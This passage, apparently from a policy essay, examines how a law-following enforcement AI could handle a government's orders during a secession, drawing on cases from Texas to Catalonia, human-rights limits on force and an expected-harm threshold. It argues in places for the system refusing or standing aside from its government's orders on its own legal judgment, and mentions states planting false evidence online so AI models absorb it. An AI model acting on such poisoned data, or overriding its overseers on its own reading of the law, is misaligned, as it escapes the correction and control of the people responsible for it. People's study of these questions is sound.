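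A forecast that judges would probably rule against a province also gives the province no reasoning to dispute. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that prediction is not enough on its own because explanations play a crucial role in the legal system. One method discussed at the workshop lays out an argument as a graph, so that people can check each step and its legal source. That would help the province's lawyers find a mistake, provided the graph reflected how the system had actually reached its decision.

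### One judge and every system

If AI systems across a government follow the courts, a single trial judge could change what all of them do. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this would put judges under growing pressure, and that even honest judges would spread their mistakes and unusual legal philosophies much further than they do now. They suggest that disputes about the law governing these systems should go first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because the public needs to accept the results.

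Alberta's case shows why having three judges decide, instead of one, might help. One judge stopped the separatist petition, and an appeal judge later said that parts of the ruling made her uneasy. Three judges might have reached the same result, but that result would have been harder to blame on one person's opinions.

In a secession, however, drawing judges from the whole country favours the union. If a fifth of the judges come from the province, a random panel of three will include no provincial judges about 51 per cent of the time and a majority of them only about 10 per cent of the time. The province would have reason to object even if nobody rigged the draw. The law could instead give each side one seat and have those two judges choose the third, which would make the panel more like an arbitration tribunal.

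### The union's highest court

A ruling from the union's highest court has the advantage of ending the matter for everyone who accepts the court's authority, as it did when Spain's Supreme Court applied an amnesty it disliked. The judges hear both sides and publish reasons that the losing side can criticise. They also don't always give the union what it wants. Canada's Supreme Court, for example, imposed a duty to negotiate on the government that had asked for its opinion.

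But the court is part of the state that the region wants to leave. In Spain, the two houses of parliament choose eight of the Constitutional Court's twelve judges, the government chooses two and the judiciary's governing council chooses two. Regional parliaments can only propose candidates to the Senate. Canada reserves three of its nine Supreme Court seats for Quebec, but the federal government appoints all nine judges. Maurice Duplessis, Quebec's premier for much of the 1940s and 1950s, said that the court, like the Tower of Pisa, always leaned the same way.

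A government could also capture the court before a crisis. In late 2015 Poland's new parliamentary majority elected three judges to Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already filled. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that a panel including one of these judges was not a tribunal established by law. An AI system required to obey the tribunal would have had to decide whether such a panel counted as the tribunal. A government would also have more reason to capture a court that its enforcement systems obeyed automatically, because a few appointments would then give it control of the police and the banks as well.

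Some constitutional lawyers deny that the other branches must always accept a court's reading of the constitution. Supporters of judicial supremacy in the United States usually cite *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that courts have the duty "to say what the law is". Departmentalists reply that the president and Congress may interpret the constitution for themselves when carrying out their own duties. Moderate departmentalists say officials must obey the judgment in a particular case but need not apply its reasoning to other cases.

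Lincoln took roughly the moderate position in his first inaugural address. He was thinking of *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. He accepted that such a decision bound the parties to the case, but said that if the court could irrevocably fix policy on vital questions, the people would "have ceased to be their own rulers".

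Less than three months later Lincoln went further and did not comply with a ruling by Chief Justice Taney. In May 1861 soldiers had arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer accused of burning railway bridges to keep Union troops from reaching Washington. Taney ordered the army to bring Merryman before a judge. The commander refused, because Lincoln had authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review a detention. Taney then ruled that only Congress could suspend it. In July Lincoln asked Congress whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to keep the government from breaking that one.

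An AI system that followed the courts would have released Merryman, and one that followed the president's reading of the constitution would have held him. The union's judges also might not take the union's side. That June, Taney wrote privately that a peaceful separation would be better than a Union under military rule.

*Dred Scott* is a good reason not to treat judges as infallible. But if an enforcement AI followed full departmentalism, its government would define the limits of its own power, and the system would again follow the government's lawyers. The moderate version is more workable. The system would obey any court order in the particular case, such as an order to unfreeze an account, but its developers could still debate how far to apply the court's reasoning to other cases.

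### The member's own courts

If the system followed any court that the province set up, the province could make its exit lawful by appointing judges who favor secession. This risk is smaller with courts that already sit in a departing member, because they often rule against its government.

In September 1995, seven weeks before Quebec's referendum, Justice Robert Lesage of the Quebec Superior Court found that the provincial government's plan to declare sovereignty without a constitutional amendment seriously threatened Canadians' constitutional rights. He refused to stop the vote. In Catalonia, a judge of the region's own High Court ordered the police to keep polling stations closed. In Alberta, the province's trial court blocked the petition.

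Canada's federal government appoints the judges of the superior courts in Quebec and Alberta, and Catalonia's High Court is part of a single Spanish judiciary, so these courts are not fully the member's own. An instruction to follow "the member's courts" would have to specify whether it means the courts in the territory or the courts that the territory's government controls, because they may give opposite answers.

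Members of a treaty-based union have courts that are more clearly their own. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in approving a European Central Bank bond-buying programme, and that the EU court's judgment did not bind Germany. The EU court maintains that it alone can declare an act of an EU institution invalid. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them six months later, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence. The two courts never agreed, but the politicians had time to settle the matter and no reason to use force.

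### Outside judges and the Åland Islands

The International Court of Justice belongs to neither side, but a province cannot sue there because only states can be parties to a case, and they must consent. A departing member can at best hope that a UN body will ask for an advisory opinion, as the General Assembly did about Kosovo. The court took 21 months to answer that request and did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to leave.

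Before that court existed, the League of Nations used two temporary commissions to handle a dispute over the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking archipelago between Sweden and Finland. Soon after Finland became independent in 1917, nearly all the islanders who signed petitions or voted asked to join Sweden. Finland replied that the matter was its own affair. In 1920 the League's Council asked three jurists whether it could deal with the dispute.

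In the League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920), three jurists concluded that the League's Council could consider the dispute over the Aaland Islands. They argued that Finland had not yet been a fully formed state when the dispute began, so it could not rely on the usual rule that a state decides what happens to its own territory. *The Aaland Question* recounts that the Council accepted their conclusion in September 1920, despite severe criticism from Finland's representative, and appointed three more people to propose a solution.

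The second commission, known as the Rapporteurs, agreed that the Council could act but rejected part of the jurists' reasoning. In their report to the League of Nations, they maintained that Finland had been an autonomous state since 1809 and that its sovereignty extended over the islands. Two expert bodies appointed by the League had thus disagreed on a central legal point within a year, although neither had a stake in the outcome.

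The Rapporteurs did not regard self-determination as a rule of international law. They thought a minority could separate only as "a last resort", when its state would not or could not give it effective guarantees. When they asked the islanders' leaders what Finland had done wrong, they heard only minor complaints. They recommended that Åland stay Finnish, with protection for its language, but that the islanders get a vote on leaving if Finland refused to give the guarantees.

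Their reasons were partly political. They praised Finland for resisting Bolshevism and thought taking territory from it would be an odd way to show gratitude. They also weighed the wishes of about 25,000 islanders against those of the 350,000 other Swedish speakers in Finland, most of whom opposed separation. A system predicting their decision from legal texts alone would have missed much of what persuaded them.

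The Council followed their advice in June 1921. Sweden protested but accepted the result, and Finland agreed to the guarantees. Jansson (2020), in *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level*, finds that the arrangement did not always work well in its first three decades, though the islands' autonomy later became relatively successful. The League had some advantages that a federation in crisis may lack. The islanders had been peaceful, and Sweden and Finland both wanted good relations. Nobody had an urgent reason to send in troops during the year the League took to decide.

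### The Badinter Commission

The commission on Yugoslavia began its work during a war. Croatia and Slovenia had declared independence in June 1991, and in August the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, decided to hold a peace conference and set up an arbitration commission. According to Craven (1996), in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*, the Community appointed three of the five members, the presidents of the French, German and Italian constitutional courts. Yugoslavia's federal presidency was supposed to choose the other two but could not agree, so the first three picked the heads of the Spanish and Belgian constitutional courts. Robert Badinter of France chaired the commission, which had no Yugoslav member.

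The Badinter commission gave fifteen opinions between late 1991 and 1993. In the first, it found that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution", so it did not have to decide whether a republic could lawfully secede from a state that still existed. *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* (Pellet, 1992) explains that Serbia's main question was whether the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia had a right to self-determination, and that another concerned the borders between the republics. The commission answered that those Serbs were entitled to minority rights, and that the old internal borders became international ones that nobody could change by force.

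The commission's authority was weak from the start. Craven points out that no treaty supported it, its opinions were not binding, and the chairman of the peace conference redrafted questions that Serbia had submitted. In June 1992 Serbia and Montenegro argued that the commission had no power to answer three new questions. It replied that Serbia had itself sent it questions earlier. Craven finds some of its reasoning on this challenge "largely opaque and even confused". In April 1993 the conference sent it six more questions. About two weeks later Belgrade denounced the move, in what Pellet calls very violent terms.

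Other governments used the opinions when it suited them. In January 1992 the commission found that Macedonia met the Community's conditions for recognition and that Croatia did not yet fully meet them. Within days the Community's members recognised Croatia, but they delayed recognising Macedonia because Greece objected to its name. A system that followed the commission would have treated both republics differently from the governments that had created the commission.

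The opinions had more effect on who would succeed Yugoslavia. Community governments cited the commission when they refused to accept Serbia and Montenegro as Yugoslavia's sole successor, and Craven thinks its view also influenced the UN. The government in Belgrade complained that other governments were treating advice as judgments. The opinions did not prevent the war in Bosnia, which began in April 1992.

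### A body agreed in advance

The League and the Community each created a commission after the dispute had begun. Two sides could instead choose a body before either knows what outcome it will want. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) considers a similar arrangement for AI agents that carry out a state's orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty.

Such agents could apply the general rules of treaty interpretation, which give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But several readings may be defensible, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect each state to want agents that give some weight to its own interests, as its lawyers do. Opposing states' agents could then act on different readings of the same clause. A state might also spread false evidence online about how governments have applied the treaty, hoping AI models would absorb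 it.

They therefore suggest that a treaty could name a tribunal whose interpretations the agents on both sides would follow. The tribunal could rule on invented cases before a real one arose. This would be especially useful for secession, because the judges could say whether 54 per cent is enough while nobody knew which side the answer would help. They could also say what happens if talks fail, which the Canadian judges left open. The rulings would still leave gaps, since real crises rarely match invented cases.

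How judges are appointed matters too. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body as a warning about poor design. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. The Badinter Commission's rule for filling empty seats avoided that problem but left Yugoslavia without a judge.

Even a body that both sides accepted beforehand may fail to settle the dispute. Under Sudan's 2005 peace agreement, a commission including five foreign experts was to define the area of Abyei, whose residents would vote on whether to join the south. Its report was supposed to be final and binding, but Sudan's government rejected it. Arbitrators in The Hague drew new boundaries in 2009, and both sides accepted them, but Sudan's army seized Abyei in 2011. The official vote has never taken place. If both armies had depended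 on AI systems that refused orders contrary to the arbitrators' ruling, seizing the area would have been harder, but only until either government could replace or retrain its system.

### What each authority had said at the time

The five secession disputes show how much guidance a system could have found at the time. In the Catalan dispute, the president of the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European governments, wrote to Puigdemont in June 2017 that any referendum had to comply fully with Spain's constitution.

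| Case and date | Central government | Union's highest court | Member's institutions | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, early 1861 | Buchanan: secession unlawful, but no power to coerce a state. Lincoln, from 4 March: secession void, federal law still applies | No ruling on secession | Convention and voters: Texas has left. Governor Sam Houston refused to swear loyalty to the Confederacy and lost his post | None existed |
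| Quebec, October 1995 | Opposed independence but had not asked for a ruling | No ruling on secession | Government: it could declare sovereignty after a Yes vote even if talks failed. Superior Court: the plan threatened constitutional rights | No ruling |
| Catalonia, 1 October 2017 | The vote is illegal | Referendum law suspended; final judgment still to come | Parliament: the vote is binding. High Court judge: the police must stop it | Venice Commission's president: a vote must comply with Spain's constitution |
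| Kosovo, February 2008 | The declaration is void | No ruling on the declaration | Assembly: Kosovo is independent | UN envoy had recommended independence; Security Council had not agreed on Kosovo's status |
| Alberta, May 2026 | Clarity Act: no talks without a clear question and a clear majority | 1998 opinion: no unilateral secession, but a duty to negotiate after a clear vote | Government: the petition may go ahead. Trial court: it may not | No ruling |

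A system that followed only existing rulings of the union's highest court would have had a ruling to follow in Catalonia and Alberta, but not in Texas, Quebec or Kosovo. In Alberta, the ruling covered a unilateral departure but not whether the petition was lawful.

A system that followed the central government would have had instructions more often, though they would not always have stayed the same. In Texas, the government's position on using force changed with the president. In Quebec, Ottawa opposed independence, but that would not have settled what a system should do after a narrow Yes vote.

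The member's institutions agreed with each other only in Kosovo, where the Serb deputies had stayed away from the Assembly. A system told to follow the member would have had to choose between a governor and a convention in Texas, and between politicians and judges in Quebec, Catalonia and Alberta. No international body had given a binding answer on a right to leave in any of the five cases, and the two sides had not agreed beforehand on a neutral tribunal in any of them.

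The predictive approach could have filled most of the gaps in the column for the union's highest court. Kosovo's case was easy to forecast because Serbia's 2006 constitution describes Kosovo as part of Serbia. In Quebec's case, a forecast would probably have been right about unilateral secession but missed the duty to negotiate. Texas was harder to forecast because several of the judges in early 1861 came from slave states. One of them, John Campbell of Alabama, opposed secession but resigned that spring and later worked for the Confederate government.

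Nearly all the forecasts would have favoured the union, because they would have been forecasts of how the union's own court would rule. Switching to the International Court of Justice would have removed that bias in Kosovo's case but made the prediction much less certain. Finding out whether the forecasts were right would also have taken years. The Canadian opinion came 34 months after Quebec's referendum, and *Texas v. White* came eight years after Texas seceded.

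## What should the system do while the answer is unsettled?

An enforcement AI that receives the federal government's three orders has to respond within hours or days, long before a court is likely to rule on the secession. It can still check whether the law allows each order.

### Lawful exit and lawful force

Coercion needs its own legal basis even when a secession is plainly unlawful, as Buchanan recognised in 1860. Modern human-rights law usually requires that a law authorise the coercive measure (legality), that no milder measure would achieve the aim (necessity), and that the harm not outweigh the benefit (proportionality).

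In the hypothetical case, both sides accept that federal law applies until the province's chosen date, thirty days away. Until then, the system could assess all three orders under ordinary federal law, including the rights that law gives the people who organised the vote.

Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 37 on the Right of Peaceful Assembly*, adopted in 2020, states must justify any restriction on political gatherings. They may restrict a gathering to protect their territorial integrity "against a credible threat or use of force", but the committee thinks peaceful gatherings will pose such a threat only in exceptional cases. States may not use restrictions to stifle the pursuit of self-determination.

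This guidance applies to all three orders. The right covers organisers' planning and fundraising, so freezing their accounts could violate it. Closing the crossings could stop people from travelling to a rally. Police may detain people in advance to keep them away from a gathering only in the most exceptional cases, and only with proof that they intend to commit or incite violence there. A list of everyone who organised the vote would not meet that standard. Police have a separate power to arrest someone for a crime already committed, so the system would need to know the charge.

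The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) require police to try non-violent means before using force. If a gathering is unlawful but peaceful, officers must avoid force or, where that is not possible, use as little as they can. They may fire at people only to stop a grave threat of death or serious injury. Political instability does not justify breaking these rules, and governments must not punish officers who refuse orders to use force in breach of them.

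Neither document is a treaty, though the committee was interpreting one that binds most states. A federation could also declare an emergency and suspend the right of assembly, but only if the life of the nation is under threat and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The committee bars police, without exception, from using fully autonomous weapons at gatherings where those weapons can kill participants without meaningful human intervention. Under that rule, an enforcement AI could never decide by itself to shoot at a crowd of separatists, however unlawful their cause.

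### Judging the order instead of the secession

After Catalonia's referendum, courts and investigators examined the police's use of force without reopening whether the vote was lawful, and they reached different conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2017) found that national forces had at times used excessive force in all three places it investigated, a city and two villages. In 2018 a Barcelona judge closed 43 injury complaints, mostly because the force seemed proportionate (Spain in English, 2018). In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from two injured voters (Catalan News, *Human Rights court dismisses cases against Spain’s crackdown of Catalan referendum*, 2021). Another Barcelona court found evidence of possible abuses and was about to try 46 officers, but it applied the amnesty to them instead (Catalan News, *Amnesty granted to 46 Spanish police officers accused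 of baton charges*, 2024).

So the legality of force can also be hard to judge, but everyone involved had a shared set of tests and could examine videos, injuries and orders. The judges who acquitted Trapero, the Catalan police chief, wrote that force against "defenceless citizens" was no way to secure compliance with even a legitimate order, according to a translation in Green Left, an activist newspaper.

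The same approach works for closed boundaries. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia helped stop people from freely crossing the lines around Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions. According to the Council of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that Russia had committed multiple violations there, including excessive force and ill-treatment. Those findings concerned what happened to people at the lines, and they would stand whether or not the regions had a right to leave Georgia.

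An enforcement AI could often refuse an order on this basis, or carry out a milder version, without taking a view on the secession, but not always. Suppose a statute lets the government freeze the funds of any "unlawful authority", and a judge has signed an order that freezes the provincial government's funds but spares wages and hospitals. The order's legality then depends on whether the provincial government is unlawful. Proportionality can raise the same problem, because preventing a break-up is a legitimate aim, and a weighty one, only if the break-up is unlawful.

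### Comparing the two mistakes

If the system cannot avoid the question, it can at least compare the harm of wrongly treating the secession as lawful with the harm of wrongly treating it as unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an AI agent take some legal risk but do not say how much. A simple calculation is one way to decide the amount.

Let p be the probability that the exit is lawful, A the harm of coercing a lawful exit, and B the harm of standing aside from an unlawful one. Coercion is a mistake only if the exit is lawful, so its expected harm is pA. Standing aside is a mistake only if the exit is unlawful, so its expected harm is (1 − p)B. Coercion has the lower expected harm only if

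pA < (1 − p)B, which is the same as p < B/(A + B).

If A is 9 and B is 1, the system should coerce only if the chance that the exit is lawful is below 10 per cent. If A and B are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If an exit has a 30 per cent chance of being lawful, the system should stand aside under the first pair of values and coerce under the second, so whoever sets A and B has as much influence as whoever interprets the law.

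A high value for A is defensible because coercion may kill people, whereas a province that left unlawfully could still negotiate its return. The federal government would reply that an unlawful exit can also lead to deaths, and that B should include the citizens who lose their country against their will.

American judges know this calculation from the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). In that case, Judge Richard Posner considered when a court should issue a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the trial. He proposed granting it only if the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of refusing the order, exceeds the defendant's chance of winning multiplied by the harm of granting it. This is the formula above if the province is the plaintiff and the order would stop the coercion. He added that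 harm to third parties counts too.

Critics attacked the idea at once. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called such efforts "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner himself wrote that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors and that he meant only to show how they relate. An enforcement AI should likewise use the formula only to see how the factors relate. If it reported a threshold of 10 per cent to a minister, it would be presenting someone's guess about A and B as a measurement.

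The formula also assigns no harm to coercing an unlawful exit, although people were injured in Catalonia at a vote that was plainly unlawful. If H is the harm that coercion does even when the exit is unlawful, the threshold becomes (B − H)/(A + B − H). With A at 9, B at 1 and H at 0.5, it falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If H is as large as B, coercion never has the lower expected harm, even if the exit is certainly unlawful. Proportionality leads to the same conclusion.

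Waiting for a ruling is a third option. It costs the province months of independence if it was entitled to leave, and it costs the federation months of control if the province was not. Suppose that this cost is 0.45 in either case, that the ruling is correct, and that the system can still act on it when it arrives. With A at 9, B at 1 and H ignored, the expected harms are:

| Chance that the exit is lawful | Coerce now | Stand aside | Wait | Least harmful |
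|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.45 | Coerce |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 80% | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Stand aside |

Waiting is best when the chance is between 5 and 55 per cent, but this depends heavily on how fast the court works. If each month of waiting adds a loss of 0.15, the table applies to a ruling that takes three months. The opinion on Kosovo took 21 months, and on these numbers a ruling that took more than six would never be worth waiting for.

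### When the law has no answer

All of this assumes that the legal question has an answer. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is hard to discern from law that is indeterminate. If the law is only hard to discern, p can measure how confident the system is about the answer. If the accepted sources do not determine whether 54 per cent is a clear majority, there is no answer to be confident about. Setting p at 50 per cent would wrongly imply that one side is right and the system cannot tell which.

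A developer could redefine p as the chance that a court will find the exit lawful, but this works only if both sides accept the same court. If the federal and provincial courts each claim the final say, the chance might be 2 per cent in one and 98 per cent in the other. The average, 50 per cent, is a bad forecast of either court's ruling.

A rule without probabilities is safer here. The system would list the readings of the law that competent lawyers could defend and carry out an order only if every reading permits it. During the thirty days, for example, federal police could arrest an arsonist, but they could not seize the provincial ministries if one defensible reading gave the province a right to prepare for independence. A system run by the province would have to follow the same rule, so it could not help provincial police take over federal customs posts.

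The rule becomes too strict once the thirty days are over. On the province's reading, federal police would then have no authority in the province, so a federal system could not even help them arrest a murderer. On the federation's reading, new provincial courts could not try him. The developer would need an exception that lets whoever already does ordinary policing continue, much as Chase upheld acts "necessary to peace and good order" in Confederate Texas. Someone would also have to decide which readings are reasonable, and the two sides will disagree about that too.

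### Four default rules

A developer has to choose what the system does if its legal analysis runs out. There are four obvious defaults, which would lead to different responses to the three orders:

| Default | Freeze the accounts | Close the crossings | Help with arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stand aside | No | No | No |
| Hold the existing position until a court rules | Block unusual transfers by either government, keep paying wages | Keep the usual rules at the boundary | Only for ordinary crimes |
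| Allow only reversible measures | Hold disputed public money where neither side can spend it | Inspect goods but let people through | Serve a summons but detain nobody |

Obeying the union by default favors the union whenever the law is unclear, while standing aside favors the departing member. Both rules are easy to program and predict, but neither depends on how much harm an order would do. A system that always stood aside, for example, would refuse to block a suspicious transfer of public money even for an afternoon.

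Holding the existing position looks fairer, but the two sides may disagree about what that position is. The federation would use the position on the day before the vote, and the province would use the position on the day after, when its parliament already had a mandate. The developer could avoid some of this argument by fixing the date in advance, for example as the day a government first announces a referendum.

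The European Community tried something similar in July 1991, when it persuaded Slovenia and Croatia, in talks on the island of Brioni, to suspend their declarations of independence from Yugoslavia for three months. The OSCE's *Brioni Agreement signed* lists a ceasefire and a commitment to negotiate among the other terms. The suspension helped to end the fighting in Slovenia, but it did not preserve the status quo. According to The Slovenia Times, Slovenia's move to independence sped up, and by 18 July the Yugoslav leadership had decided to withdraw its troops. The three months ended in October, before the Badinter Commission gave its first opinion.

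Allowing only reversible measures lets a later ruling undo a mistake, but a measure that is technically reversible can still do permanent harm. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, but a family that missed its rent may have lost its home by then. A provincial government that could not pay nurses for a month might lose power, and returning the money would not put it back in office. Besides checking that a command can be reversed, the system would have to assess whether a court could restore the people affected to their earlier position.

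The last two defaults probably work best together. The system would keep public services and ordinary policing as they were and add only measures that a court could later undo. Courts already have a method for making this kind of choice.

### The test for a stay

A stay is a court order that suspends a law, a decision or a case until judges can decide the main dispute. The leading Canadian authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *RJR -- MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1994), in which two tobacco companies wanted to delay new health warnings on cigarette packets while they challenged the law behind them. The court asked three questions:

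1. Is there a serious question to decide? The threshold is low. The claim only has to be neither frivolous nor vexatious, and judges normally avoid examining its merits at length.
2. Would the applicant suffer irreparable harm without the stay? "Irreparable" refers to the kind of harm and not its size. It means harm that money cannot measure or that a later judgment cannot cure.
3. Which side would suffer more from the wrong interim decision, taking the public interest into account? This is the balance of convenience.

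The companies passed the first two parts of the test. Redesigning the packets would cost about $30 million, which they might never recover from the government even if they won. They lost on the third part because the court gave more weight to public health than to the finances of two very profitable firms. An appeal judge used the same test when she let officials verify the signatures on Alberta's separatist petition, as CBA Alberta (2026) explains.

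An enforcement AI could use these questions to decide which of the federal government's orders to carry out. If the constitution does not mention secession, a 54 per cent vote probably raises a serious question about the province's rights. Freezing the organisers' household savings could do irreparable harm and would barely help the federation, so the system should refuse. But it might agree to freeze a federal grant that the province is about to spend on embassies. The federation might never get the money back if the province had no right to leave, and a delay of some weeks would do the province little harm.

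The courts have also found ways to protect both sides. In a 1922 case that the Canadian judges cite, a court stopped Ontario from enforcing a disputed tax against a man but made him pay the same amount into court, to be held until it ruled. The system could treat federal taxes collected in the province the same way. In Posner's case, the company that won the injunction had to post a $5 million bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proved wrong. A federal government that wanted a freeze could likewise be required to guarantee compensation first.

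The Canadian court gave little weight to preserving the status quo. It saw no merit in doing so for its own sake when someone alleges a violation of fundamental rights, since people use those rights to challenge the existing order. It also held that a government has no monopoly on the public interest, although judges should usually presume that a public authority acts for the public good. In a secession, two elected governments could both claim that presumption.

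The test fits secession badly in one respect. The court made an exception for interim decisions that would in effect settle the whole case, for example because a right "can only be exercised immediately or not at all". In those cases, judges must look more closely at who is likely to win. The court expected such cases to be rare, but in a secession they could be common, because whoever controls the territory in the meantime may keep it. If the order is to occupy the ministries, the system would therefore have to assess whether the secession is likely to be lawful, which is the question it was meant to postpone. The test works much better for an order about one bank account.

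An enforcement AI applying the test would be judging its own government's order, mostly on that government's evidence, whereas a judge hears both sides and works for neither. The province should at least be able to send the system its arguments, and a court should be able to review its decision quickly.

### If standing aside decides the outcome

The system can decide the dispute by refusing to act as surely as by carrying out a raid. In thirty days a province could take over the tax offices, swear in its own judges and persuade foreign governments to deal with it. If a court then held the secession unlawful, the federation might need an army to enforce the ruling, and many more people could die than if the system had closed the crossings at the start. Lasting control can also gain legal recognition under the principle of effectivity. A federal minister could fairly say that a system that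 stands aside to stay neutral has sided with the province.

A time limit reduces this risk. The system's refusal could lapse after, say, three weeks unless a court extended it, which would give the province a reason to go to court quickly. But if the system starts obeying once its refusal lapses, the federal government has a reason to delay the hearing. The Canadian judges warned of the same danger in ordinary cases, where enforcing every law until a court strikes it down might encourage a government to drag out the dispute. The developer could make the deadline count against whichever side caused the delay, but someone would have to decide which side that was. A deadline also doesn't help if the two sides recognise different courts.

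Graded measures help more. The system could refuse to arrest ministers but still guard federal buildings, protect federal tax records and hold disputed revenue. These steps would make it harder for the province to establish control before the ruling. They would not stop a province that already had loyal police and its own money. The system could restrain such a province only with the kind of force it had refused to use.

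People acting in bad faith could also exploit a rule that favours restraint. A regional strongman could stage a vote, pay three professors for opinions in favour of secession and publish hundreds of articles citing them. If the system stands aside whenever it finds a serious question, this manufactured doubt could be enough to stop it from acting. The federal government could also manipulate the system, by inventing an emergency.

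The system could count only legal sources that predate the dispute, such as a constitutional clause, a treaty or an earlier judgment. It could also require evidence that the vote was genuine, and treat a weak claim as a reason for caution about arrests but not about holding money. These rules would exclude most invented claims, but also some honest new ones. They would have excluded the argument for a duty to negotiate with Quebec, for example, until Canada's Supreme Court accepted it in 1998.

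The hardest objection concerns people inside the territory who do not want to leave, or whom the new authorities threaten. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Serbs and Croats fought for ten hours in Croatia on the day the leaders at Brioni accepted the suspension. Later that week, it reported that observers expected Belgrade to let Slovenia go but to resist Croatia's departure because so many Serbs lived there. A promise by two governments to leave the legal position unchanged does not protect a village from its neighbours, and if the federation's systems stand aside, the minority may have nobody to call for help.

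The system should therefore have a separate duty to protect people from violence, whether or not the exit is lawful. It could send police or ambulances when anyone is attacked, including when federal supporters attack separatists. The United Nations principles already let officers use force to defend others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury. To keep this duty narrow, the developer could require the system to have evidence of a specific threat before sending officers and to withdraw them once the threat has passed.

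But governments often present an intervention as a rescue, as Russia did in Crimea. Police who enter a town to protect a minority may also end up controlling it, and the province would have good reason to suspect that this was the plan. An outside force that both sides accepted would be more credible, if one could arrive in time. A duty to prevent violence would also not protect other things a minority may lose, such as the Cree's treaty rights or a family's citizenship, because police cannot preserve those while a court considers whether the province had a right to leave.
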